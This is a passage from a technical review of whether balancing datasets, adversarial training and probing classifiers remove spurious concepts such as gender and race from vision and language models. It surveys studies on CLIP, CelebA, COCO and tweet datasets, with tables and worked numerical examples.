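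CLIP models pick up correlations from their training data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of almost 200 million people in LAION-400M, a dataset of captioned web images. They then counted how often each gender appeared with particular words. A linear fit to these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion.

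Whether differences in bias between source models survive adaptation is less clear. Ramos and colleagues took ten CLIP models with similar ImageNet accuracy but different levels of bias and connected each to the same language model, so that the combined model could answer questions about images and write captions. They compared bias before and after adaptation 28 times, using different measures and attributes. The strongest correlation was 0.61 (p = 0.06), and none was statistically significant.

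This is weak evidence that bias does not transfer. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could have missed moderate effects. Bias in the source models was also hard to measure consistently. When Ramos and colleagues divided the photographs into groups, the model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on photographs with guitars.

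Ramos and colleagues found that the average similarity between the models' representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994. They suggest that the adapted models became alike because all of them had to fit the same language model. If so, the choice of source model would matter less, but the adapted models could still share the same bias. Their failure to find reliable transfer also complicates the frozen-layers explanation, because they froze both CLIP and the language model and trained only a small two-layer network between them.

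### Balancing CLIP's own training data

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, studied how quickly balanced data can change what a CLIP model has learned. They trained more than 150 models, each on a billion image–text pairs, and switched between original and balanced data partway through training. They balanced the data by choosing a weight *q* for each example so that

| E[ *q* (*s* − π) *y* ] | ≤ ε

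for every combination of gender and occupation. Here *s* is 1 if the example shows a given gender, π is the desired share of that gender, *y* is 1 if the occupation appears, and ε is a small tolerance. A second constraint keeps the overall share of each gender close to π. They used the weights to decide which examples to keep, and discarded about 10% of the data.

They measured two kinds of bias, which responded very differently:

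- Representation bias is a general preference for one gender, such as rating "man" as a better description than "woman" for images that give no evidence of either. It depended mostly on the data the model saw last. Balanced data in the final 10% of training reduced it substantially.
- Association bias is a link between gender and something else, such as an occupation. It changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, and it made little difference whether those data came first or last.

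Association bias is the closer match to concept transfer. If the same pattern holds for finished models, briefly fine-tuning them on balanced data would weaken a learned association without removing it. Even the final 10% of training in these experiments used 100 million pairs, far more than most target datasets contain. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the data from the start, while Wang and Russakovsky recommend correcting the target dataset.

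Balancing from the start did not remove the associations either. In a larger test, the researchers trained SigLIP, a newer variant of CLIP, on ten billion examples. They showed the model a man and a woman and asked which one had a given occupation. For each of three sets of photographs, the table gives the largest gap for any occupation between the probability of choosing the man and the probability of choosing the woman, in percentage points.

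| Training data | FairFace | UTKFace | MIAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.8 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| Balanced | 29.9 | 33.7 | 20.5 |

Between 72% and 88% of the gap remained. Balancing raised SigLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 77.0% to 77.5%. In the main set of CLIP models, balancing improved classification but made the models worse at matching images with captions. It had no statistically significant effect on how well those models recognised gender, so the reduction in bias did not come from removing gender from the features.

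Choosing a larger source model is not a dependable alternative. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 vision-language models without adapting them. Parameter count had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy and 0.48 with worst-group accuracy for hair colour in CelebA. The correlation was only 0.05 on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead the model about the type of car. In 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger model averaged 4.2 points lower on the worst UrbanCars group, although the results varied widely.

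The training data were a better guide to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Dataset size had a correlation of 0.41 with it. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The networks also differed, although Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to filtering alone. These results can help someone choose a source model, but they do not show how much of the difference would remain after fine-tuning.

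### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies separately varied the source model's reliance on the spurious concept, the concept's presence in the target data, the number of trainable layers, the learning rate and the amount of target data. An experiment that did so could start with two source models trained to judge age, one on data with a κ of 0.8 and the other on data with four equal groups. Researchers would adapt both to target datasets of the same size containing only women, four equal groups, or faces with a κ of 0.8. They would repeat this with frozen and trainable encoders, several learning rates, and between about 500 and 50,000 target images.

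Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with a yellow square in place of gender, because they can add or remove a square without changing anything else. For each adapted model, they would report how much of the difference in reliance between the two source models remained. That would separate inherited reliance from anything the models learned from the target data.

Full fine-tuning on four equal groups would be the most informative case. If the inherited reliance fell to zero as the number of images or the learning rate increased, balanced data can overwrite it, and Salman and colleagues' CelebA models were trained on too little data or too gently. If the reliance levelled off above zero for gender but disappeared for the square, the likely cause would be something about gender that equal group sizes do not balance.

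## Does balancing one concept balance the features that go with it?

Balancing a dataset by gender can leave unlabelled features associated with gender, such as long hair, correlated with the label. In the best-known evidence that this matters, Wang and colleagues balanced two photograph collections by gender and found that the trained networks exaggerated the link between gender and the labels as much as networks trained on the unbalanced collections.

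### Leakage and amplification

Model leakage is an attacker's accuracy at predicting a person's gender from the network's outputs. Dataset leakage is an attacker's accuracy at predicting it from only the photograph's true labels, such as "plate" and "knife". Guessing gives 50% accuracy in both cases. Amplification, as in the adversarial experiment, is model leakage minus the leakage from true labels with random errors added until their F1 score matches the network's.

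Wang and colleagues balanced the data by removing images until neither gender appeared with any label more than α times as often as the other, so α = 1 is full balance. On COCO they reached only α = 1.08, because one photograph can contain many labelled objects. All figures below except the image counts are percentages or percentage points.

| Training data | Images | Dataset leakage | Model leakage | Equally inaccurate labels | Amplification | F1 |
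|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 60.5 | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| COCO, α = 2 | 15,473 | 56.8 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 9.7 | 52.0 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2 | 63.2 | 52.9 | 10.4 | 42.9 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3 | 76.9 | 56.5 | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0 | 74.8 | 53.2 | 21.6 | 33.9 |

After balancing, the true labels contained almost no information about gender, but the network's predictions still contained some. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled features, such as the children in their cooking example. Suppose a balanced dataset has 900 men and 900 women who are not cooking, and children appear with 90 of the men and 270 of the women. If the network has learned to associate children with cooking, and wrongly predicts "cooking" for a third of the pictures with children, it makes this mistake for 30 men and 90 women, so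 its predictions are correlated with gender even though the labels are not.

### How strong is the result?

The balanced COCO set had only about a quarter of the original images, and the network trained on it was much less accurate. A network with fewer examples may depend more on whatever is easiest to see. The adjustment for accuracy does not rule this out, because it assumes that errors are random. The α = 2 row is better evidence, because that setting kept two thirds of the images and lost less than two points of F1, yet amplification barely changed. The experiment did not include a network trained on 6,156 images drawn at random, which would have separated the effect of balance from that of dataset size.

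The choice of test images may matter more. Wang and colleagues say they evaluated every model on the original test set, where gender still correlates with the labels. If the attacker used those images too, even perfect predictions would have leaked gender at about 68%, and balanced labels would be the wrong comparison. Labels from the original COCO data leak about 58.8% at the balanced network's F1. With that figure, amplification would be about 4.4 points, less than half the original 9.9. The same change for imSitu gives about 19.6 points, close to the original 20.5, so the imSitu result is more reliable than the COCO result.

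### Gender clues in balanced benchmarks

More recent work supports the premise that balancing the numbers of men and women leaves other clues to gender in place. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) drew samples with equal numbers of men and women from four image collections, then trained classifiers to predict gender from one kind of information at a time. Classifiers given only a list of the objects in the picture were 71% to 81% accurate, depending on the collection. Those given only the background, with the person blacked out, were 58% to 66% accurate.

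These clues also distort measurements of bias. One common way to test a vision-language model for bias is to ask it questions such as whether the person in a photograph could become a teacher, and compare how often it answers "yes" for men and for women. When Hirota and colleagues masked 10% of the objects, the bias score of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, changed by 20% on average. Masking objects in one collection of photographs moved another model, Qwen2-VL, from least biased to second most biased. Changing the brightness, a weak clue to gender in most of the collections, usually shifted the scores by less than 10%.

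Percentage changes can look large when the original score is small, and the correlation between how well a feature predicts gender and how much altering it shifts the score was only moderate, at 0.31 for models that answer questions and 0.54 for CLIP models. Still, part of a gender gap on one of these benchmarks may come from models responding to objects and backgrounds. Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone could label and balance all such features, so they recommend reporting how much each bias score changes when the features are altered.

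### When balancing works

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, use causal diagrams to work out when balancing should succeed. A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. In their simplest case, the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5, and each image has a band of red or blue noise at the top:

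digit shape ← label ← hidden cause → colour → noise band

A hidden cause makes label and colour correlate, but neither affects the other. Balancing removes the correlation and leaves the rest of the causal diagram unchanged. On test images where label and colour were uncorrelated, balancing raised accuracy from 71.7% to 88.0% and worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%. A probe could no longer recover colour from the features, which suggests that the network had not learned it. None of these networks had inherited a reliance on colour from a source model, so the results don't show whether balancing can remove one.

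Schrouff and colleagues prove that the best predictor on balanced data is reliable if the original data meet two conditions:

- Among examples with the same label, the part of the input that carries the real evidence does not vary with the concept.
- For a given value of the concept, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label or the real evidence.

The second condition fails when the data contain an unlabelled clue. The researchers added a green cross on the left or right of each digit image, and its position matched the label about 85% of the time. They balanced colour but not the cross. Accuracy on uncorrelated test images was 76.9% overall but only 55.5% for the worst group.

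Balancing can also fail when one visible feature depends on both the label and the concept. Suppose the only clue to age is rough skin, which appears on everyone who is old, male or both. With 100 faces in each of the four groups, 300 have rough skin and 200 of those are old. The best prediction is a two-thirds chance of "old" for rough skin and zero for smooth skin. All the men have rough skin, but only half the women do, so the average predicted chance is two thirds for men and one third for women. Every young man gets the label "old" because he has rough skin. When Schrouff and colleagues built a digit task this way, worst-group accuracy was zero despite perfect balance.

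Even when the data meet both conditions, a new head can fail if the frozen encoder mixes the evidence with the concept, as in the earlier example of fixed-feature transfer.

### When balancing creates a dependence

In the digit examples, the label determines what the image looks like. In other tasks, the input helps to determine the label. Suppose that readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, and that their votes depend on how detailed it is and on whether the reviewer is well known:

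detail → vote ← reviewer's fame

Here fame is the spurious concept. In the original data, half the reviews by famous reviewers are detailed, and so are half the reviews by other reviewers, so detail and fame are independent. The next table shows the effect of reweighting the reviews so that fame no longer predicts the vote.

| Review | Original: helpful / unhelpful | Reweighted: helpful / unhelpful |
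|---|---|---|
| Detailed, well-known reviewer | 100 / 0 | 67 / 0 |
| Brief, well-known reviewer | 50 / 50 | 33 / 100 |
| Detailed, unknown reviewer | 50 / 50 | 100 / 33 |
| Brief, unknown reviewer | 0 / 100 | 0 / 67 |

Each kind of reviewer now has equal weight on helpful and unhelpful reviews, so being well known no longer correlates with review helpfulness. But balancing has created a correlation between being well known and writing brief reviews. Only a third of the weight for well-known reviewers is on detailed reviews, compared with two thirds for unknown ones. When well-known reviewers get few votes, their reviews tend to be brief, and balancing gives those reviews extra weight.

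The new correlation can interfere with other defences. A penalty that makes predictions independent of fame would leave the network free to use detail on the original data, but would discourage it from using detail on the reweighted data, even though detail is real evidence. Schrouff and colleagues saw signs of this with Amazon reviews, where a penalty of this kind made performance more stable on the original data but, at medium strengths, less stable on balanced data.

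This analysis is harder to apply to photographs, where nobody knows the full diagram. When Schrouff and colleagues balanced hair colour and gender in CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the average of 83.9%. Starting from ImageNet features raised worst-group accuracy only to 72.6%. Further tests suggested that another attribute was interfering, but did not identify it.

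### Could engineers balance everything?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that labelling and balancing more features cannot, in general, fix a problem caused by unlabelled ones. They were responding to a 2021 proposal by Gardner and colleagues, which described an ideal language dataset as one in which no single word predicts the label.

One example has four training phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no word predicts sentiment on its own. A network can still get every phrase right by memorising pairs of words, and may then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

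Balancing the pairs as well would remove this shortcut, but it would also remove the evidence that "not" reverses the meaning of "good", because each pair would appear equally often with both labels. If engineers balance every combination of features in a dataset, they leave nothing to learn from it. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing would be useful.

They also argue that some correlations are worth keeping. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about the situation can reasonably assume that the recipient is happy. Removing that correlation by balancing the data would make a model worse at understanding ordinary language.

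The argument is against balancing every concept, but most engineers want to balance only one or two. In the 1,000 faces, balancing age and gender leaves wrinkles available as evidence of age. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation. They also make an exception for social biases, where a default assumption based on gender or race can do harm. Eisenstein concluded at about the same time that people need knowledge of the subject to decide which correlations are harmful, which would favour balancing a chosen list of concepts.

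Balancing even a very long list of features may not be enough to remove a model's bias. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, reweighted language datasets to reduce the correlations between labels and thousands of individual words at once. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the word "nobody" appears in 2,368 training examples labelled "contradiction" and only 13 with either of the other two labels. Models trained on the reweighted data were somewhat less biased, but there was still strong evidence that they favoured the labels usually paired with particular words. Models without pre-training also showed this bias, so features inherited from pre-training cannot be the whole explanation.

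Serrano and colleagues offer two reasons. Reweighting does not make the exceptions more varied, and it strengthened the correlations between labels and pairs of words. The "nobody" example shows how those correlations could strengthen. Balancing that word alone would require weighting each of the 13 exceptions about 364 times as heavily as an example labelled "contradiction". Any phrase that occurred in one of the 13 would then become a strong clue to that exception's label.

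### When the share of a group matters

Engineers sometimes balance group sizes without considering people's labels. The 1,000 faces already include 500 men and 500 women, but κ is 0.8. Equal group sizes may still help if a network has seen too few examples of one group.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied a group's share of the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of examples fixed. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether its fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source. Neither a group's share of the pre-training data nor the original model's accuracy on that group reliably predicted whether more examples from the group would help.

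What did predict it was how differently the pre-trained model represented the groups. Alloula and colleagues measure this with the total variation distance ε. Among examples with the same label, it is the largest possible difference between two groups in the probability that their features fall in any given region. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For two heads trained on the same frozen features, they prove that

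change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the proportions of the groups can change either group's accuracy by at most four percentage points.

In two large X-ray models, balancing the data by gender or race made little difference. Balancing by X-ray angle or procedure type, which the models represented more distinctly, raised average group accuracy by about two to three points. These results can help engineers decide which data to collect, but they do not establish whether balancing removes a spurious correlation, because the researchers varied each group's share of the data and not how strongly group and label correlated.

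### Several spurious concepts at once

Correcting for one spurious concept can make a network look more dependent on another. In 2023, Zhiheng Li and colleagues reported this for the UrbanCars dataset and called it the Whac-a-Mole effect. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) explains how it can happen in a simple linear model.

Suppose that signs of age match the label for 85% of faces, gender for 80%, and eyeglasses for 90%. If the three are independent within each age group, the best head weights each by its log-odds: 1.73 for signs of age, 1.39 for gender and 2.20 for glasses. The table gives the "old" score for old people whose age is visible, so a negative score means a wrong answer.

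| Person | Nothing balanced | Gender balanced | Glasses balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old man with glasses | 5.32 | 3.93 | 3.12 |
| Old woman with glasses | 2.55 | 3.93 | 0.35 |
| Old man without glasses | 0.92 | −0.46 | 3.12 |
| Old woman without glasses | −1.85 | −0.46 | 0.35 |

After balancing gender, the head misclassifies old men without glasses, whom it used to classify correctly. The weight on glasses has not changed, but being male no longer helps the head classify them correctly. The worst group's score still improves, and Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy never falls in this model as engineers deal with more of the spurious concepts. Balancing glasses alone is enough here, because signs of age then outweigh gender.

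In simulations, the theory correctly predicted whether each group's accuracy would rise or fall in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. The theory assumes that engineers randomise the concept in every training example. When Alavi randomised it in half of them, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Deep networks trained on images with several artificial clues showed the same general pattern.

Deep networks may also change how much they rely on the remaining concepts. *MiMu* (2025) reports experiments on ImageNet-9, a small version of ImageNet, in which backgrounds misled models more than watermarks did. When both were available in training, performance was between the results for each one alone, which the researchers interpret as less reliance on the background. If the two compete, removing the watermarks could increase reliance on the background. This would change what the network actually uses, unlike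 the shift in Alavi's model.

### Relying on an absent concept

A network can also learn from the absence of a concept. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-lesion classifier on images with a colourful patch beside every benign lesion and no malignant one. They first tried a standard correction, which penalises the network when the patch contributes to the "benign" score.

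This leaves a loophole because the classifier compares two scores. If the patch no longer adds anything to the "benign" score but subtracts 2 from the "malignant" score, a lesion with a patch is still more likely to be classified as "benign" than the same lesion without one. Hesse and colleagues therefore added a second penalty on the patch's effect on the "malignant" score. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the reversed test, only the malignant lesions had patches.

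| Correction | No patches | Reversed patches | Malignant lesions with patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 2 | 0 |
| "Benign" score only | 77 | 41 | 17 |
| Both scores | 81 | 59 | 43 |

The reversed test shows that the full correction did not remove the bias. The corrected network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one. Hesse and colleagues take its performance on images without patches, where it did as well as a network trained on patch-free data, as a sign that they had removed the bias.

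If the patches themselves were balanced, so that they were equally common beside benign and malignant lesions, their presence or absence would not help to predict the diagnosis.

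## Does an adversary at chance mean the concept is gone?

Engineers usually judge adversarial removal by the adversary's accuracy. If it is at chance when training ends, they conclude that the features no longer encode gender, even through clues that balancing can miss, such as long hair. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg checked this conclusion by training another classifier on the features after adversarial training.

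### A new probe of the same design

They used two collections of tweets. The first included an estimate of each author's race, based on the tweet's wording and the author's location. The second contained tweets by 436 people whose gender and age range were known. The encoder learned to predict either a tweet's sentiment, using emojis deleted from the tweet as labels, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. In the main experiments κ was 0.5, so guessing would give 50% accuracy on both the task and the hidden attribute.

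On the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race fell to 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same design as the adversary, on the same tweets. This probe was right on 56.0% of the 10,000 test tweets. Sampling error at that size is about half a point, so luck does not explain the difference. On a fresh set of 166,000 tweets, the probe reached 59.7%.

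For every other pair of task and attribute, the adversary also ended near 50%, but the new probe did not.

| Task and hidden attribute | New probe, no adversary in training | New probe, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, without → with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 → 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 → 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 → 75.6 |
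| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 → 72.5 |

Adversarial training did remove some information. For race in the sentiment task, it cut the probe's advantage over guessing by more than half, from 14.5 points to 6.0. For gender, it cut the advantage by only about a sixth, although the adversary's score suggested that the information was completely gone.

### Why a later probe can succeed

The adversary learns from features that the encoder keeps changing to make the adversary's current weights predict less accurately. Suppose gender appears in two features, each +1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and the adversary currently uses only the first. The reversed gradient then changes only the first feature. Once that feature has shrunk to zero, the adversary gives everyone the same score and its accuracy is 50%, but the second feature still identifies every man.

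If training continues, the adversary will start to use the second feature. The encoder then suppresses that feature, and gender may reappear in the first with its sign reversed. The two networks can repeat this cycle, so the adversary is often at chance even though gender is always encoded somewhere in the features. Unlike the adversary, a probe trained afterwards has fixed features and as many training steps as it needs.

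Elazar and Goldberg found the gap surprising and tested other explanations. One was that the encoder and adversary had fully removed the concept from the encodings of the training tweets but had not generalised to new ones. They trained new probes on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the encodings of the training tweets still contained the concept. Tweets for which the probes consistently identified the author's race contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes disagreed. A rare word appears in few training updates, which may give the encoder little opportunity to learn to remove that word's information about race.

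### Stronger adversaries

A stronger adversary should leave less for a later probe to find. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raised its weight λ, and trained against several adversaries with different random initializations. The table shows how far the later probe's accuracy was from 50%, in percentage points. For the larger and more heavily weighted adversaries, it gives the best result from several settings.

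| Adversary | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mention) | Age (mention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| One, standard | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| One, larger | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| One, with λ above 1 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Five together | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

No method worked best everywhere, and none reached zero. The lowest figure for age came with a fall in task accuracy to 69.0%. Using several adversaries makes sense in the two-feature example, because one may use a feature that another ignores. With ten adversaries, however, the encoder could not learn the main task at all. Combining the methods did not help, nor did restarting the adversary periodically or training it alone before it affected the encoder.

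In the unbalanced sentiment task, with κ = 0.8, the probe's advantage was 23.5 points without an adversary and 10.6 with the standard one. Using five adversaries reduced it to 8.6, but using a single larger adversary raised it to between 13.8 and 19.4. The researchers trained and tested these probes on balanced tweets, so the probes could not use sentiment to predict race.

The same problem has appeared in more recent work with a better-trained adversary. Paul and colleagues studied age prediction from mouse gene activity, using an adversary with several layers to predict sex, tissue, measuring equipment and source dataset. They updated the adversary five times for every two adversarial updates of the encoder. During training, the adversary's predictions became much less correlated with the true attributes, but a plain logistic regression fitted afterwards still predicted those attributes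 much more accurately than it did with shuffled labels. The regression's accuracy usually fell as they strengthened the adversary, though not steadily.

A linear probe therefore detected information that a larger, nonlinear adversary had apparently stopped detecting. Paul and colleagues add that some of this information may be unavoidable when an attribute correlates with age.

### An encoder can use the concept and still pass the test

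So far the new probe has been the more reliable judge. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a probe can mislead too, even in conditions that should suit it. They begin with three assumptions:

- The encoder is frozen, and its features divide neatly into task features and concept features.
- A linear rule can predict the concept perfectly from the concept features alone.
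- Consider the ideal probe, which uses only the concept features. On the training examples closest to its boundary, the task features also predict the concept.

The analysis covers linear classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Long training with logistic loss approaches this solution when a linear boundary can separate the classes. The analysis also assumes that the features are centred on zero and the classifiers have no adjustable threshold.

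Their lemma states that such a probe will give some weight to the task features, even though the concept features already allow 100% accuracy. Tilting the ideal probe's boundary by a small angle θ to include the task features multiplies the concept features' contribution by cos θ, a loss of about θ²/2. The task features enter with a factor of sin θ, or about θ. For a small enough tilt, the gain exceeds the loss, so the margin grows. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that a task classifier will use the concept even when it does not need to.

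In the theorem about adversarial removal, a trainable linear layer follows the frozen encoder, and a linear head and a linear adversary both take that layer's output. The ideal layer would pass on only the task features. Kumar and colleagues prove that there is another layer that also depends on the concept, gives the head a wider margin and leaves the adversary's accuracy unchanged.

This second layer also scores better than the ideal one on the combined adversarial objective if two further conditions hold. First, the label and the concept agree on the examples nearest the ideal task boundary. Second, the concept features help the head on those examples more than they help the adversary on its own hardest examples. Training would then move away from the ideal layer even if it started there.

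Four faces are enough to show the problem. The task feature is positive for old people and negative for young ones, and the concept feature is +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. The added layer reduces each pair of features to one number. It can either keep only the task feature or project the pair onto the diagonal, which means adding the two features and dividing by √2.

| Face | (Task feature, concept feature) | Task feature only | Diagonal |
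|---|---|---|---|
| Old man | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Old woman | (3, −1) | 3 | 1.41 |
| Young woman | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.41 |
| Young man | (−3, 1) | −3 | −1.41 |

The task feature alone and the diagonal both classify everyone's age correctly. The margin is 1 with the task feature alone and 1.41 with the diagonal, so a head that maximises its margin does better with the diagonal. In both cases, an adversary without a threshold predicts gender correctly for two of the four faces, so its 50% accuracy doesn't distinguish the two options.

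The diagonal nevertheless depends on gender. Editing the old man into a woman changes his features to (1, −1) and lowers his score from 1.41 to 0, which is on the boundary. A new face of an old woman with faint signs of age and features (0.5, −1) would score −0.35 and get the label "young", even though the task feature alone would classify her correctly.

Balancing does not prevent this. The label and the concept agree for two of the four faces, so κ is already 0.5. But those two faces are the hardest to classify by age, and they determine the margin.

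Allowing the probe a threshold makes it more misleading. If it labels every face with a task feature below 2 as a man, it is right about three of the four faces. On the diagonal, each value belongs to one man and one woman, so no probe can do better than 50%. Someone who chose between the two by probe accuracy would therefore reject the task feature, which ignores gender, in favor of the diagonal, which uses it.

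### Why probe accuracy stops near κ

On real data with a correlation, a successful defence should leave an ordinary probe above 50% accuracy. As in the earlier 80% example, a probe can still guess gender with accuracy κ from features that contain only age. Kumar and colleagues found that after adversarial training on MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy levelled off at a value that rose with κ.

A probe accuracy of κ does not establish that the concept is gone, because features that still depend on the concept can give the same accuracy. Testing the probe on balanced data, as Elazar and Goldberg did, keeps the probe from benefiting from the label, but the example of the four faces shows that this test does not settle whether the features depend on the concept.

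Kumar and colleagues therefore measure what the classifier does. They take the examples in which the label and the concept disagree, such as young men and old women, and define the spuriousness score of a classifier *f* as

ψ(*f*) = | 1 − Acc(*f*) / Acc(clean) |

Both accuracies are for those examples only. The clean classifier is trained on data with a single value of the concept, such as photographs of women only. If it correctly classifies 80% of the young men and old women, and *f* correctly classifies 60%, the score is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. A score of zero means *f* does as well as the clean classifier.

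The score depends on a good reference. Training only on women does not push a network toward using gender, but Salman and colleagues found that it can leave an inherited reliance on gender in place. The reference would then be biased as well, and the score would be too low. This matters more for concept transfer than for the text experiments in which Kumar and colleagues introduced the score. On their synthetic dataset, where they could change the concept directly, the score correlated at 0.83 with the resulting change in predicted probability.

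### Results on four text datasets

The theorem covers frozen features and maximum-margin training, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without those restrictions. For the three real datasets, they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa together with a linear adversary, using a gradient-reversal layer. They tried values of λ from 0.00001 to 2 and kept the one that removed the concept best.

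| Dataset | Task | Concept | Spuriousness score after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words | Lower than after ordinary training, but well above zero |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention a user? | Author's gender | No significant reduction |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the sentiment positive? | Author's race | No significant reduction |
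| Synthetic-Text | Does the sentence contain number words? | Sentence length | Above zero, compared with zero after ordinary training |

In the synthetic case, adversarial training made the classifier rely on the spurious concept, which ordinary training had not done. The same thing happened on MultiNLI when they started from a clean classifier, trained only on sentences without negation words. Its spuriousness score was low at first and rose once adversarial training began. They propose routinely checking that a removal method does not turn a classifier that ignores a concept into one that uses it.

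These experiments used small samples, with about 8,000 training examples for each real dataset, and a single linear layer as the adversary. They are good evidence that this common form of adversarial removal can backfire, but weaker evidence about larger or multiple adversaries. Kumar and colleagues do conjecture that any method built on a probing classifier will fail in similar ways.

### Encoding is not use

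Kumar and colleagues also criticize Elazar and Goldberg for counting it as a failure of adversarial removal when the new probe recovered race. The probe's success shows only that the features encoded race, not that the sentiment classifier used it.

The objection is correct about the finished classifier. But Elazar and Goldberg wanted features from which no later classifier could recover race, and their probe still recovered it. The probe is the relevant test if someone will fit a new head to the encoder; otherwise, it is enough to test the finished classifier.

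| Result | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The training adversary is at chance | This adversary cannot predict the concept with its current weights | Whether another classifier could |
| A new probe beats chance on balanced data | The features are statistically related to the concept | Whether the head uses that information |
| Several kinds of new probe are at chance | The features contain little information that those probes can find | Whether changing the concept would change the features |
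| The spuriousness score is near zero | The classifier does about as well as the reference when label and concept disagree | Whether a new head would use the concept |

Even for a later head, probe accuracy is only a rough guide. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the encoder with the lowest gender-probe accuracy was not the one that gave the best biased head.

### Adversaries at several layers

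One response to these failures is to apply the adversary earlier in the network. A perfect adversary on the final features would be enough in theory, but by then the concept may be so mixed with useful information that the encoder cannot remove it without losing that information too.

Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Concept Removal*, attach linear adversaries to several layers at once. They fit a linear probe at each chosen layer and penalise the squared length of its weight vector, instead of rewarding the encoder for raising the adversaries' losses. They reason that the weights should be near zero when the layer contains nothing the probe can use to predict the concept. They train the probes on a separate set of examples with and without the concept, so the main training images need no concept labels.

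They first tested the method on handwritten digits with background stripes whose angle indicated the label. In one network, whose middle layers were much wider than its last, using an adversary only on the final features gave 84% accuracy on digits without stripes. Adding an adversary at the widest middle layer raised this to about 98%. They recommend placing adversaries just before the points where a network narrows sharply.

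The next table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on more familiar benchmarks. The figures for ordinary training and group DRO come from Youbi Idrissi and colleagues.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 |
| Adversaries at several layers | 83.9 | 68.2 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 |

The method improved results on CelebA but made them much worse on Waterbirds. Klochkov and colleagues suggest that networks absorb low-level properties such as backgrounds too deeply for the method to remove. In a separate experiment, where the task was to distinguish professors from primary school teachers, the accuracy of a linear probe for gender fell to chance at the last layer. They used only linear probes there, so a nonlinear probe might still have detected gender.

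### Removing a concept with algebra

Another response is to avoid training two networks against each other. Iterative null-space projection trains a linear probe to predict gender from the features, removes the direction the probe used, and repeats this with a new probe until none succeeds. The encoder is already trained, so the features stay fixed while each probe trains.

This method still has the problem described in Kumar and colleagues' lemma. If the probe puts weight on signs of age, removing its direction damages those signs and mixes them with gender. They started from classifiers that ignored the concept, which a good removal method should leave unchanged. On MultiNLI, removal eventually reduced the classifier to guessing at every level of correlation above κ = 0.5. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because on the synthetic data with κ = 0.8, changing the sentence length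 shifted the predicted probability by about 25% by the time task accuracy began to fall.

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses a concept by removing the concept with null-space projection. Kumar and colleagues saw performance drop even in models that had not used the concept, which weakens this test.

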